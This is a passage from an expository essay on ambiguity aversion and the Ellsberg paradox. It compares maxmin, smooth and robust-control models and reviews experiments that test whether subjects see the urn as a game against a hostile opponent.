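which is a straight line in *q*. If black pays more than yellow, the worst share is 0 and the best is 2/3, so the weighted average is the value at *q* = 1/4 × 2/3 = 1/6. If yellow pays more, it is the value at *q* = 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2. These are exactly the shares at which the agent with the narrow set finds its worst cases.

Many other combinations of range and caution lead to the same bets. For example, the agent could consider 10 to 50 black balls possible and give the worst case a weight of 7/8. Or it could follow Ellsberg's formula over the full range, with equal weights on the worst case and on a best estimate of 1/3. An observer who sees only these bets cannot tell mild caution over a wide range from extreme caution over a narrow one.

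The uniqueness of *C* doesn't settle the question. Only one set fits the bets if the agent goes by the minimum, but the bets don't show that it does. They don't even require a set of priors. Schmeidler had earlier represented such preferences by a single non-additive probability, whose values for separate events need not add up to its value for their union. Here it would be 1/6 for black, 1/6 for yellow and 2/3 for black or yellow. Gilboa and Schmeidler point out that for a large class of non-additive probabilities, including this one, the appropriate average equals a minimum over a set of priors. A single non-additive belief can therefore explain the agent's bets without an adversary.

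The same question arises with ordinary bets. Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2002), in *Differentiating Ambiguity and Ambiguity Attitude*, cite an experiment in which Craig Fox and Amos Tversky asked 90 pedestrians on the Berkeley campus what they would pay for bets on future temperatures, with a prize of $100. On average they would pay about $41 for bets on San Francisco and $25 for bets on Istanbul. They may have thought a wider range of probabilities possible for Istanbul, or they may have disliked betting on a place they didn't know.

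### Separating the set from the attitude

Ghirardato and colleagues tried to separate belief from dislike of unknown odds using choices alone. They call a preference for *f* over *g* unambiguous if it still holds when both acts are mixed with any third act in any proportion, so that no chance to hedge could reverse it. They proved that there is a unique closed, convex set of priors such that the preference is unambiguous exactly when *f* has at least as high an expected utility as *g* under every prior in the set. They interpret this set as the ambiguity the agent perceives. An index between 0 and 1 measures the weight the agent gives the worst case in the set, with the rest going to the best case. The derivation does not assume that the agent likes hedges, so it also works for people who seek out unknown odds. For a maxmin agent, it yields Gilboa and Schmeidler's set, with an index of 1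 for every act whose value depends on the unknown odds. By this measure, a maxmin agent is as averse as possible to the ambiguity the agent perceives.

This gives every pattern of choice one description, but the description may not fit the agent. Both agents in the table are assigned the set from 15 to 45 black balls and an index of 1, which is wrong for the agent that had the full range in mind. An agent that weighted the worst and best cases equally on this urn would always use a share of 1/3, and would be classified as perceiving no ambiguity. Ghirardato and colleagues acknowledge that they may classify someone who is aware of ambiguity but disregards it as not perceiving it. They also count every departure from the independence axiom as a sign of ambiguity, although people depart from it even when they know the odds. Their set is best understood as a summary of the ambiguity that shows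 up in choices.

Gajdos, Hayashi and colleagues (2008), in *Attitude toward imprecise information*, take another approach and include what the agent has been told. Their agents rank pairs, each consisting of an act and a set of distributions known to contain the true one, so we can ask how much an agent would give up for better information about the same bet. Under their axioms, the agent shrinks the set it was told towards its centre and applies maxmin to the result. The size of the shrunken set relative to the original is a number ε between 0 and 1. At ε = 0 only the centre is left and the agent maximises ordinary expected utility, while at ε = 1 it uses the whole set.

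The agent knows that the share of black balls in the urn is between 0 and 2/3, so the centre is 1/3. If it finds a bet on black as good as a known 1/6 chance of the same prize, it is giving up a 1/6 chance to avoid the imprecision. The centre is 1/3 above the worst case, so the agent's ε is 1/2. An agent told that the urn holds 15 to 45 black balls, and that valued the bet at the same 1/6, would have an ε of 1.

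The number ε measures how the agent responds to what it was told, and that response can include beliefs. A subject who hears that there may be 0 to 60 black balls might reason that experimenters rarely fill urns so unevenly, narrow the range to 15 to 45, and then go by the worst case. This subject's ε would again be 1/2. To distinguish this subject from an agent that always shrinks the set by half, the experimenter can announce that there are 15 to 45 black balls. That agent will then value the bet on black at 1/4, while the subject learns nothing new and stays at 1/6. Gajdos and colleagues derive a constant ε from their axioms, so staying at 1/6 would violate them.

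Gajdos and colleagues also support the attitude reading more directly. They define a limited sense in which one set of distributions is more precise than another, and show that an agent that always prefers the more precise set must, given some other conditions, satisfy uncertainty aversion. A dislike of imprecise information is therefore enough to explain why an agent likes to hedge. Outside the laboratory, though, an observer often has no agreed set to start from, and Gajdos and colleagues offer no theory of where such sets come from.

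### The smooth model

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2002), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making Under Ambiguity*, give beliefs and attitude separate places in the formula. Their agent has a second-order prior *μ*, which says how likely each distribution is to be the right one. It values an act at

$$V(f)=\sum_{P}\mu(P)\;\varphi\!\left(\sum_s P(s)\,u(f(s))\right)$$

The inner sum is the act's expected utility under one distribution. The function *φ* represents the agent's attitude to not knowing which expected utility is correct. If *φ* is a straight line, the agent is indifferent to ambiguity and maximises ordinary expected utility. If *φ* is concave, the agent dislikes a spread in the possible expected utilities, much as a risk-averse person dislikes a spread in income.

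Suppose the agent thinks the sixty balls are equally likely to be all black or all yellow, and let *φ(x)* = −e^(−*αx*)/*α*, where a larger *α* means more aversion to ambiguity. A bet on black has an expected utility of 0 in one case and 2/3 in the other. The known chance of winning that the agent finds equally good is

$$c=-\frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\!\left(\frac{1+e^{-2\alpha/3}}{2}\right)$$

As *α* approaches 0, *c* approaches 1/3, the value for an ambiguity-neutral agent. *c* is about 0.28 at *α* = 1, 0.07 at *α* = 10 and 0.007 at *α* = 100. As *α* grows without bound, *c* approaches 0, the maxmin value. Klibanoff and colleagues therefore describe maxmin with a given set as the extreme case of their model in which ambiguity aversion is infinite.

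The agent's beliefs have not changed. It still thinks an urn full of black balls is as likely as an urn without any. In the limit, it would make no difference if the agent gave the urn without black balls only one chance in a thousand, since any positive probability leads to the same minimum. On this reading of maxmin, the worst-case distribution is one the agent has not ruled out, and we can't tell from the formula how likely the agent thinks it is.

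The smooth model can also describe the man who would bet on his best guess when only pennies are at stake. A smooth curve is nearly straight over a small range of utilities, so the agent hardly reacts to ambiguity when the stakes are small. The minimum has a corner where the worst case switches from one distribution to another, and the corner stays sharp however small the stakes are.

To find *μ*, Klibanoff and colleagues use bets on which distribution is right. With the urn, this would mean betting on the number of black balls and then opening the urn to count them. These bets give the observer evidence that bets on the draw do not. But the model assumes that the agent has definite probabilities for the possible compositions, and Gilboa and Schmeidler's subject had too little information to form a prior. Someone who cannot say how likely a ball is to be black may find it no easier to say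 how likely the urn is to hold 23 black balls.

Klibanoff and colleagues explain why economists care about separating beliefs from attitudes toward ambiguity. Suppose an employer and a worker have the same information about output, and we want to know how the best contract changes if the worker becomes more averse to ambiguity. In the maxmin model we could give the worker a larger set of priors, but a larger set could equally mean that the worker has less information. If we instead treat the set as representing only information, the employer and the worker have the same extreme aversion, and we can't make the worker more averse.

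### Whether a formula can reveal a motive

Nehring's objection that such theorems only redescribe choices applies to all these models. He argues that, however suggestive the formula, we cannot formally infer anything beyond behaviour from behaviour alone. He mentions other explanations that would fit Ellsberg's bets. People might have different attitudes to risk for different sources of uncertainty, or they might have ordinary subjective probabilities but fail to use them coherently.

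One defence accepts the point but values the suggestion anyway. Nehring himself cites an article in which Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argue that suggestiveness is a proper part of a representation theorem's contribution. This defence is reasonable if the aim is to come up with hypotheses, but it doesn't show that the suggested motive is the real one.

A better answer uses evidence about the agent besides its choices between acts. Ellsberg, for example, asked people for their reasons. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* does this formally with two rankings. It is objectively rational to choose *f* over *g* if *f* does at least as well under every prior in the set, which leaves many pairs of acts unranked. It is subjectively rational to choose *f* over *g* if *f*'s minimum expected utility is at least as high as *g*'s, which ranks every pair.

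On the urn with the full range, the objective ranking puts black-or-yellow above red but leaves red and black unranked, because red is better only if there are fewer than 30 black balls. Suppose a cautious agent completes the ranking by choosing a known chance of winning over any bet that is not at least as good under every prior. The agent then chooses any positive known chance over a bet on black, since there might be no black balls, and so values the bet at 0, as maxmin does. The comparisons that the agent can make without caution now determine the set of priors, and caution explains the use of the minimum.

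This lets us ask the two agents in the table whether a bet on black is better than a known one-in-ten chance whatever the urn holds. Both would choose the bet on black, but they will answer the question differently. The agent that considers 15 to 45 black balls possible will say yes, because even 15 would give the bet a one-in-six chance of winning. The agent that considers the full range possible will say no.

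Nehring also thinks that ambiguity shows up most directly in acts the agent cannot rank. From this he derives a version of maxmin in which the set used for decisions equals the set of priors the agent finds reasonable. He calls the result only a "semi-rational" response to ambiguity, because he thinks a rational agent would look for robust choices instead of avoiding ambiguity. But in both his derivation and the two-ranking model, if we have independent evidence of which priors the agent finds reasonable, the set can represent a belief about what is possible, while taking the minimum expresses caution, and neither amounts to a belief that the worst case is true.

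### Optimism and pessimism as players

Suppose an urn holds black, white and green balls in completely unknown proportions, and an agent again gives the worst case a weight of 3/4 and the best case 1/4. The agent values a bet on black and a bet on white at 1/4 each. A half-and-half mixture of the two bets wins with a probability between 0 and 1/2, so the agent values it at only 1/8. It prefers either bet to the mixture, which violates uncertainty aversion, so on this urn, unlike Ellsberg's, no set of priors makes the agent a maxmin chooser.

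Mira Frick, Ryota Iijima and Yves Le Yaouanq represent such agents by a game between two inner forces, Optimism and Pessimism. Optimism picks a set of priors *D* from a collection 𝒟, and Pessimism then picks one prior from that set:

$$V(f)=\max_{D\in\mathcal D}\;\min_{P\in D}\;\sum_s P(s)\,u(f(s))$$

If the collection contains only one set, Optimism has no choice and the formula is maxmin. If every set contains only one prior, Pessimism has no choice and the agent judges each bet by its best case. On Ellsberg's urn with the full range, the best-case agent prefers black to red, and red-or-yellow to black-or-yellow, which is the pattern Ellsberg found in a minority of people. The agent with the three unknown colours falls between these extremes, because Optimism assigns a quarter of the probability to whichever colour pays best and Pessimism assigns the other three quarters to whichever pays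 worst.

A cautious version of the model from 2025 adds a second game in which Pessimism picks the set and Optimism picks the prior from it, and the agent uses the lower of the two games' values. The best-case agent then becomes a worst-case agent, because Pessimism can choose among the sets with one prior each. More generally, the agent may still dislike some hedges, but the values it gives a bet and the opposite bet can no longer add up to more than the value of the prize.

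In these models the adversary is one side of a conflict within the agent, so the outside world need not be hostile. Choices alone may not reveal whether anyone has such a conflict. The agent with the three unknown colours makes the same choices whether Optimism and Pessimism compete over its beliefs or it calculates a weighted average.

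## How can a belief in a hostile opponent be told apart from ambiguity aversion?

A belief in a hostile opponent and a dislike of unknown odds can lead to the same choices among bets on one urn. To help tell them apart, an experimenter can keep the bets the same and change the circumstances, such as who fills the urn and whether that person can still interfere after the agent has chosen. An agent who believes in an opponent should care about these changes, while one who only dislikes unknown odds has much less reason to, as long as the odds stay equally unknown.

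### Betting on both colours

Fixed pessimism is easy to detect by asking an agent what known chance of winning it finds as good as a bet on black, and then asking the same about yellow. The earlier agent, which is convinced the urn holds 5 black balls and 55 yellow ones, answers 5/90 and 55/90, which add up to 2/3. Every agent with a single prior gives answers with this sum, because 2/3 is the probability of drawing black or yellow. A maxmin agent that considers 15 to 45 black balls possible answers 15/90 both times, which adds up to only 1/3.

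An agent that expects someone to swap the balls as soon as it names a colour will also give two low answers. The test therefore identifies fixed pessimism, but it can't distinguish an agent's belief in a hostile opponent who reacts to its choice from ambiguity aversion.

Experimenters sometimes let subjects choose their own colour, because if everyone has to bet on black, a suspicious subject may think that the experimenter left the black balls out. *Benevolent and Malevolent Ellsberg Games* (Dominiak and Duersch, 2015) discusses this precaution. It guards against a trick prepared in advance against one colour, but it won't reassure a subject who fears that the opponent will set the trick after hearing the choice.

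Even a slight suspicion of this kind can produce Ellsberg's pair of answers. Suppose an agent maximises expected utility, thinks that the urn holds 30 black balls, and puts a probability *s* on someone swapping the balls against it. It values a bet on red at 1/3 and a bet on black at (1 − *s*)/3. It values black-or-yellow at 2/3 and red-or-yellow at 2/3 − *s*/3. Without the suspicion each pair of bets would tie, so any *s* above zero decides both choices. When *s* is small, though, the agent should give up very little to bet on red. If red pays 95, black pays 100, and utility is proportional to money, the agent prefers black unless *s* is above 5 per cent.

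Kelsey and le Roux (2014), in *An Experimental Study on the Effect of Ambiguity in a Coordination Game*, offered this kind of choice to 80 students in New Delhi and Exeter. A winning bet on red paid 95, 90 or 80, while the other two colours paid 100, and the students were unwilling to accept less for red. Any suspicion or ambiguity aversion they had must therefore have been weak. They also played a game in which one player could take a safe payoff that did not depend on the other player's choice. Many took it, even when it was not part of any equilibrium. Playing safe in the game was not significantly correlated with betting on red. We would expect some correlation if people bet on red because they treat the urn as another person's move, although the other player in this game had no wish to do harm.

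An experimenter can also limit what a possible opponent knows. *Is ambiguity aversion a preference?* (Chen, 2024) describes a design in which the prize is one of two DVDs and the subject keeps her favourite secret. Nobody can rig the urn against her without knowing which DVD she wants. Chen warns that the instructions, which stressed the need for secrecy, may have given subjects the idea of an adversary.

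### The coin test

A coin toss can help show whether an agent thinks its opponent moves before or after the toss. Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin and bets on black if it lands heads and on yellow if it lands tails. The chance of winning is 1/3 whatever the urn holds, so the coin bet is exactly as good as a bet on red. Gilboa and Schmeidler's half-and-half mixture of the two bets gives the same chance. But if an opponent can refill the urn after the toss, it can leave out the colour the coin picked and reduce the chance of winning to 0.

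Howard Raiffa used such a coin in 1961 to criticise Ellsberg's choices. Suppose one urn holds 49 white balls and 51 red ones, and another holds 100 balls that are green or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on white than on either green or yellow alone. But if they let a coin choose between green and yellow, they would win with probability 1/2 whichever ball came out of the second urn, compared with 49/100 for a bet on white. Ellsberg pointed out in a footnote that he had not let his subjects choose freely among urns and colours, and that coin tosses might have affected their choices if he had. The agent may also want to go back on its plan after the toss, because once the coin has picked green, it holds an ordinary bet on green, which it liked less than white to begin with.

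Raiffa assumes that nobody tampers with the urn after the toss. A subject who suspects tampering has a good reason to refuse the coin. She no longer has that reason if the experimenter seals the urn in front of her before the toss.

An ambiguity-averse agent may refuse the coin too, without suspecting anyone. Whether it does depends on whether it takes the minimum before or after averaging over the toss:

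$$\min_{P\in C}\left[\tfrac12P(\text{black})+\tfrac12P(\text{yellow})\right]=\tfrac13$$

$$\tfrac12\min_{P\in C}P(\text{black})+\tfrac12\min_{P\in C}P(\text{yellow})=0$$

Here *C* contains every composition of the urn. The first formula describes Gilboa and Schmeidler's mixtures, in which the coin toss follows the draw. Akita and Nakamura (2025), in *Randomization and ambiguity perception*, study the case where the toss comes first. The usual extension of maxmin to this case uses the second formula. The agent expects to end up with one ambiguous bet or the other, so the coin gives it no protection.

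The next table shows how much the coin bet is worth to three agents. In both columns the toss comes before the draw. In the second column someone has an opportunity to refill the urn in between, but the two maxmin agents trust that nobody will.

| Agent | Urn sealed before the toss | Urn open until the draw |
|---|---|---|
| expects an opponent to use any opportunity | 1/3 | 0 |
| maxmin, averages over the toss first | 1/3 | 1/3 |
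| maxmin, takes the minimum first | 0 | 0 |

A single refusal of the coin therefore doesn't show that someone believes in an opponent. The sign of that belief is that they find the coin more attractive when the urn is sealed earlier.

Even this comparison depends on the maxmin agents trusting the procedure. If an agent considers tampering possible, its set of priors must include distributions in which the contents of the urn depend on the coin, and the minimum is then 0 under either formula. This agent might think tampering very unlikely and still behave like a believer.

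The experimenter can also replace the toss with numbers on the balls, making half the balls of each colour odd and half even. A subject who bets on black if the number is odd and on yellow if it is even has the same chance of winning whatever the mix of black and yellow. One ball determines both the colour she bets on and the colour drawn, so nobody can learn which colour she has bet on and react before the draw.

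Akita and Nakamura argue that an ambiguity-averse person may dislike an early coin toss. They imagine someone who knows little about the weather in Athens or Beijing and can bet on the temperature in either city. If a coin toss decides which city she bets on, she has to think about both and still ends up with an ambiguous bet. In their model, an agent can narrow its set of priors with effort, perhaps by thinking harder, and it chooses the set that gives the best result for the bets it faces.

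One of their examples, restated for an urn with only black and yellow balls, shows the effect. Suppose the agent can use any range of width 1/2 for the share of black balls, without penalty. It uses the range from 1/2 to 1 for a bet on black and the range from 0 to 1/2 for a bet on yellow, so it values either bet at 1/2. If a coin toss will decide the colour, the agent has to use one range for both bets. The lowest chances for black and yellow then add up to 1/2, whichever range it picks, so the coin bet is worth only 1/4. The agent would pay to avoid the coin toss even though it doesn't believe it faces an opponent.

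Tests of hedging give maxmin little support as a description of people's choices. Dominiak and Duersch cite an experiment in which ambiguity-averse subjects were mostly neutral towards mixing two ambiguous bets or disliked it, whereas Gilboa and Schmeidler's uncertainty aversion rules out disliking it. Jabarian and Lazarus (2023), in *A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox*, cite another test, in which subjects chose between a bet with a known 49 per cent chance of winning and a bet on an urn of green and yellow balls. The known chance was chosen by 48.1 per cent of subjects, although Raiffa said they should not choose it. That share fell after subjects watched explanatory videos, so some had probably not understood the hedge.

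### Changing who fills the urn

Ellsberg wanted his subjects to imagine that the person offering the bets knew no more about the urn than they did. Dominiak and Duersch know of no experiment that fully meets this condition. In the standard version, the experimenters both fill the urn and pay the winnings, so a subject might reasonably think they would prefer her to lose.

To find out whether subjects think this way, Dominiak and Duersch had other subjects fill some of the urns. Each urn held 10 red balls and 20 that were black or yellow. The bettors, 104 of the 169 participants, answered Ellsberg's two questions, with a prize of €4 for each winning bet. In the benevolent version, the person who filled the urn received the same winnings as the bettor. In the malevolent version, that person started with €12 and lost whatever the bettor won. In the standard version, the experimenter filled the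 urn and the instructions did not explain how.

| Who filled the urn | Bettors | Chose red, then black-or-yellow |
|---|---|---|
| a subject who gained when the bettor won | 31 | 22.6% |
| a subject who lost when the bettor won | 33 | 48.5% |
| the experimenter | 40 | 57.5% |

The benevolent version differs significantly from the malevolent one (p = 0.039) and the standard one (p = 0.004), but the malevolent and standard versions do not differ significantly (p = 0.486). Dominiak and Duersch conclude that subjects see the standard Ellsberg experiment as a game against the experimenter.

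The result counts against the view that ambiguity aversion alone explains Ellsberg's bets. The bettors in all three versions had the same information about the urn's possible contents, so a maxmin agent with a fixed set of priors should have bet the same way in each. But people's bets changed with the other person's interests. One can let the set of priors vary with those interests, but then the set includes an opinion about what the other person is likely to do, so the attitude reading includes part of the belief reading.

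The comparison between the last two rows is weaker evidence, because with groups of 33 and 40 a real difference could easily go undetected. The benevolent version may also have done more than remove a threat. A friendly filler does best by using only one colour and hoping the bettor guesses it, so the bettor has a reason to try. Many pairs tried this, with little success. Of the bettors who attempted it, 62.5 per cent favoured black, but only 52.9 per cent of the fillers who used a single colour chose black. Some bettors may have moved away from red because they had a hunch about their partner's colour, not because they had stopped being afraid.

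Game theory also fits the choices less closely than it first appears. In the malevolent game, the filler's best plan is to use 10 black and 10 yellow balls, and against that urn every pair of bets wins once on average over the two draws. Choosing red and then black-or-yellow protects the bettor because it also averages one win against any other urn. The opposite pair, black and then red-or-yellow, gives the same protection, because when the number of black balls changes, one bet gains exactly as much as the other loses. A bettor who treated the two questions as a single game and looked only at average winnings would therefore have no reason to prefer the first pair, yet only 8.7 per cent of all bettors chose the second. Dominiak and Duersch can explain this if the filler is not risk-neutral, since the second pair is then no longer part of an equilibrium. But nearly half of the bettors in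 the malevolent game favoured a single colour throughout, which the filler could exploit.

In *Interactive Ellsberg tasks* (2019), Dominiak and Duersch concluded more moderately that at least a quarter of subjects see the situation as interactive, while the rest behave as ambiguity models predict. This seems a fair reading of the figures above, where the malevolent and benevolent versions differ by 26 percentage points. People may give the same Ellsberg answers for different reasons, in which case no single interpretation of the adversary could be right for all of them.

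Chen suspects that the problem is the experimenter's knowledge, whether or not the experimenter is hostile. It is often wise to avoid a deal when the other party knows more, as when buying a used car. His participants filled one another's urns and neither gained nor lost by what they put in, so nobody who knew an urn's contents had a stake in the result.

Chen first ran a study in Zurich with 418 people in 16 sessions. Each participant chose one of two symbols, such as a heart or a smiley, to send to the others. They then valued four bets, two on a fair coin and two on which symbol most of the others had sent. In 14 of the 16 sessions, people preferred the bets on the symbols, whose odds they did not know. These choices carried no reward, so he ran five more sessions in which a correct bet paid €4 and a computer drew one symbol at random from those the others had sent. People again tended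 to prefer the ambiguous bets.

If people disliked unknown odds as such, they should have preferred the coin. But they may not have thought the odds were even, since someone who expects most people to send a heart would think that betting on it gives a better than even chance of winning. In the paid study, those who expected a larger majority for one symbol were more likely to bet on a symbol, though Chen asked about these expectations only after the bets and didn't pay for accuracy. He accepts that people could have had a small aversion to ambiguity that was outweighed by what looked like better odds. People may also feel that they understand their fellow students better than they understand an urn.

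Another way to remove the opponent is to fill the urn by a mechanical process that no one controls. Chen describes an experiment by Jörg Oechssler and Alex Roomets in which balls rolled down a sloping board studded with nails and bounced into different bags. The numbers of balls in the bags determined the contents of the urn. The students who had hammered in the nails did not know what the board was for. Most subjects were still ambiguity averse, at about the same rate as when people controlled the urn.

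This is the best evidence here against the belief reading as a general explanation, because subjects had little reason to suspect a board full of nails of working against them. Chen objects that the instructions may have hinted that subjects should avoid that urn, since they said the purpose was to make its contents unpredictable. On the other side, he reports that ambiguity aversion was absent in another experiment where fellow subjects filled the urn. The results are not fully consistent, and the source of the uncertainty seems to matter even when nobody has a motive to cheat.

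### Two balls from an unknown urn

Jabarian and Lazarus used a bet for which not knowing the odds can only be an advantage. The subject draws two balls from an urn, putting the first one back before drawing the second, and wins if they have the same colour. If *p* is the share of red balls and the rest are blue, the chance of winning is

$$p^2+(1-p)^2=\frac12+2\left(p-\frac12\right)^2$$

A bet that two balls drawn with replacement will have the same colour never has less than a 1/2 chance of winning. With 60 red balls and 40 blue ones, the chance is 0.52. For an agent that considers every composition possible, the worst case is an even split, where the bet is as good as the same bet on an urn known to hold 50 balls of each colour. Under maxmin, the agent should therefore never prefer the known urn.

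The researchers recruited 880 Americans online and kept the 708 who passed checks on attention and consistency. Each bet could win a subject $3. For each one, the subject went down a list of sums of money and reported the sum she found as good as the bet, rather than choosing directly between the urns.

| Bet | Chance of winning | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| one ball from the known urn, colour of her choice | 1/2 | 118.1 cents |
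| two balls from the known urn | 1/2 | 109.6 cents |
| two balls from the unknown urn | at least 1/2 | 101.0 cents |

Jabarian and Lazarus report that 55 per cent of subjects preferred a risky bet to an ambiguous one that always offered at least as good a chance. That figure comes from comparing the first and last rows, so part of the difference may come from a dislike of two-ball bets. In the fairer comparison, between the last two rows, 44.6 per cent put a higher value on the known urn, and its average value was 8.5 per cent higher, a difference too large to put down to chance.

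The experimenters then checked whether subjects mistakenly thought that an uneven urn was bad for them. But in a group of 179, the average value of a bet rose from 98.6 cents when the urn held 40 to 60 red balls to 132.2 cents for 60 to 100 and 207.7 cents for 95 to 100, and 147 subjects put the three in the right order. Practice with these bets did not reduce their preference for the known urn.

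Subjects might also have thought that someone changed the urn between the two draws. An opponent who saw a red ball drawn first could refill the urn with blue ones. To test this, Jabarian and Lazarus let some subjects draw one ball from the known urn and one from the unknown urn. If the known urn comes first, an opponent could react to the result by changing the unknown one. If the unknown urn comes first, the second ball has an even chance of matching the first, whatever the opponent does. Subjects who feared a reaction should have put a lower value on drawing from the known urn first, but they did not value the two orders significantly differently. In another group, 192 subjects gave almost the same value to two balls from one unknown urn as to one ball from each of two separately filled urns. If they had expected someone to tamper with the urn between the draws, they should have preferred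 the separate urns.

The mixed draws also work as a coin test, with the ball from the known urn as the coin. When that ball is drawn first, it determines the colour that the ball from the unknown urn has to match, as Raiffa's coin determined the colour to bet on. When it is drawn second, it works like a coin tossed after the draw. Both bets win with probability 1/2 if nobody interferes, but subjects valued each of them below a bet on two balls from the known urn. They did not seem to fear that an opponent would act between the draws, and they did not treat the known ball as a full hedge in either order.

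This result counts against a belief in responsive hostility, at least for an opponent who acts between draws. It also counts against maxmin as a description of these subjects. Under maxmin, people avoid the unknown urn because its odds might be worse than the known ones, and here they could not be worse. Jabarian and Lazarus conclude that people dislike ambiguity as such. An agent could still satisfy maxmin and prefer the known urn by taking the minimum separately for each draw, as though the urn's contents might differ each time, but this would contradict what the experimenters told the subjects about the urn.

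Apparent ambiguity aversion may partly be a dislike of complicated bets. Jabarian and Lazarus also used an urn that was equally likely to have each possible number of red balls, so a careful subject could work out the odds exactly. They found that aversion to this kind of complexity correlated strongly with aversion to ambiguity. People who avoid an urn because it is tiring to think about are not expressing a belief about its contents, and they may not mind unknown odds.

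### Habits learned from real opponents

Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein argued in 2009 that the Ellsberg choices could be a mistake. In a passage that Dominiak and Duersch quote, they wrote that the experiments cannot distinguish a taste for avoiding ambiguity from a model where "subjects misapply heuristics that serve them well in real-world situations". Outside the laboratory, a person who offers us a bet often knows something we don't, so wariness is sensible. On this account, the subject is wary of the urn out of the same habit, though it doesn't help her there.

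A habit of this kind falls between a belief and a dislike of unknown odds. It exists because people have met real opponents, but the subject need not believe that one is present now. In the anonymous forum post *The Ellsberg paradox and money pumps*, for example, the writer makes Ellsberg's choices and denies inferring an opponent, but admits that such an inference would not be contrived. Such a report is evidence against a conscious belief, but someone acting out of habit could say the same.

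If people are misapplying a habit, they should be willing to drop it once they see that it doesn't apply. The evidence on this is mixed. Chen cites an older study of imagined choices by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, in which 80 per cent of subjects remained ambiguity averse after advice about the paradox. In the two-ball experiment, practice bets had no effect, but videos explaining Raiffa's hedge had some. Chen's own results support the habit explanation, since subjects no longer avoided ambiguity when no better-informed party was involved. The board with nails is evidence against it, though a habit might persist for a while even in that case.

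Dominiak and Duersch reply that ordinary expected utility explains the bets without heuristics once we treat the experiment as a game. Their argument holds only for subjects who see it as a game. It would make Ellsberg's choices a reasonable response to a belief about the experimenter, whereas Al-Najjar and Weinstein consider them an error. The difference matters for advice because good evidence that nobody has rigged the urn could correct subjects who hold that belief, but subjects who are making an error might accept the evidence and still bet on red.

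Al-Najjar and Weinstein also criticised how ambiguity-averse agents behave over time, partly because such agents may turn down free information. Suppose yellow wins in any case, and the agent has to choose whether red or black will win as well. If it chooses before the draw, it takes black, which guarantees a 2/3 chance of winning. Suppose instead that the experimenter draws the ball, announces whether it is yellow, and only then asks for a choice. If the ball is not yellow and the urn holds *b* black balls, the chance that the ball is red is 30/(30 + *b*), which is at least 1/3, while the chance that it is black could be zero. A maxmin agent that updates each of its priors will therefore choose red. Looking ahead, the agent can see that it will end up with red-or-yellow, which guarantees only a 1/3 chance, so it should be willing to pay not to hear the announcement.

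If an agent believes in an opponent, it matters when the opponent moves. In *Ambiguity aversion, games against nature, and dynamic consistency*, Ozdenoren and Peck (2008) analysed a version of the three-colour urn that unfolds over time as a game against nature. According to Dominiak and Duersch, they used subgame perfection, which requires each player's plan to remain the best one at every later point in the game.

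In the example above, the agent's choice depends on when the opponent can set the urn's contents. If the opponent must do so before the draw, the agent can choose black in equilibrium only if there are at least 30 black balls, because with fewer it would do better with red. After hearing that the ball is not yellow, the agent still thinks black is at least as likely as red, so it has no reason to change its plan. But if the opponent can refill the urn after the announcement and draw again until it gets a ball that is not yellow, it can leave out the black balls, and the agent should choose red. This second agent makes the same choice as the maxmin agent that updates its priors, but for a different reason.

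Sujoy Mukerji and Marco Siniscalchi each published a reply to Al-Najjar and Weinstein in 2009. Siniscalchi argued that information is still valuable to an ambiguity-averse agent, which turns it down only because it would rather commit to a plan. In the example, the agent could accept the announcement without loss if it could bind itself to black. Hill (2020) found a hidden assumption in the argument that ambiguity-averse agents are inconsistent over time. The argument treats an earlier choice between two bets as a choice between plans for what to do when particular information arrives. Someone who chose black-or-yellow without thinking about an announcement may never have made such a plan, and so cannot be accused of breaking one.

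These replies defend the rationality of ambiguity aversion without depending on anyone believing in an opponent. Dominiak, Duersch and Jean-Philippe Lefort tested how people behave when information arrives partway through a three-colour bet. Their subjects tended to judge the remaining choice by itself instead of keeping to the choice they would have made at the start. A maxmin agent that updates each of its priors behaves this way, and so does someone who fears an opponent that can still act after the announcement. This behaviour fits less well with a belief that an opponent rigged the urn only once, before the draw.

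## What is the malevolent agent in robust control?

Robust control is a method for making decisions when the decision maker has a model and knows it is wrong in places, but not where. A central bank is in this position with its detailed model of the economy, whereas a person betting on Ellsberg's urn has only the experimenter's description to go on. Robust control also uses an imaginary opponent, but one that is penalized for departing from the decision maker's model.

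Control theory works out how to steer a system, such as an aircraft or an economy, using a model of how the system responds. According to *Acknowledging Misspecification in Macroeconomic Theory* (Hansen and Sargent, 2001), control theorists found that policies they had designed for a supposedly correct model sometimes performed much worse than they should have. From the mid-1970s they looked for policies that would work well for every model close to the one they had. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent brought this approach into macroeconomics, where most models assumed rational expectations, meaning that the people in a model know the model and don't doubt it. The economists who built these models often doubted them, and Hansen and Sargent wanted the people in the models to have the same doubts.

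### An adversary that has to pay

Hansen and Sargent's agent has a single approximating model *P*, its best guess at the probabilities of the states. It suspects that the truth may be some other distribution *Q* close to *P*. They measure the distance by relative entropy, also known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\sum_s Q(s)\,\log\frac{Q(s)}{P(s)}$$

Relative entropy is zero when *Q* equals *P* and grows as the two move apart. It is infinite if *Q* gives a positive probability to a state that *P* rules out. The agent values an act *f* at

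$$V(f)=\min_{Q}\Big[E_Q[u(f)]+\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)\Big]$$

Economists call preferences of this form multiplier preferences. Strzalecki's *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences* (2011) describes the formula as a game in which the agent picks an act and nature then picks *Q* to reduce the agent's expected utility, subject to a penalty that rises with the distance of *Q* from *P*. The parameter *θ* scales the penalty. If *θ* is infinite, nature picks *P* itself and the agent maximises ordinary expected utility.

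Suppose *θ* is 1 and the agent bets on heads, with a utility of 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Under the agent's model, the coin is fair. Nature does best by raising the probability of tails to 0.73. Expected utility then falls to 0.27 and the relative entropy is 0.11, so the agent values the bet at 0.38, the sum of the two. If nature made tails certain, expected utility would be 0, but the relative entropy would be log 2, or 0.69, and the total would be higher than the 0.5 that the bet is worth with a fair coin.

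| *θ* | Nature's probability of tails | Expected utility at that probability | Value of the bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| infinite | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| 0.1 | almost 1 | almost 0 | 0.07 |

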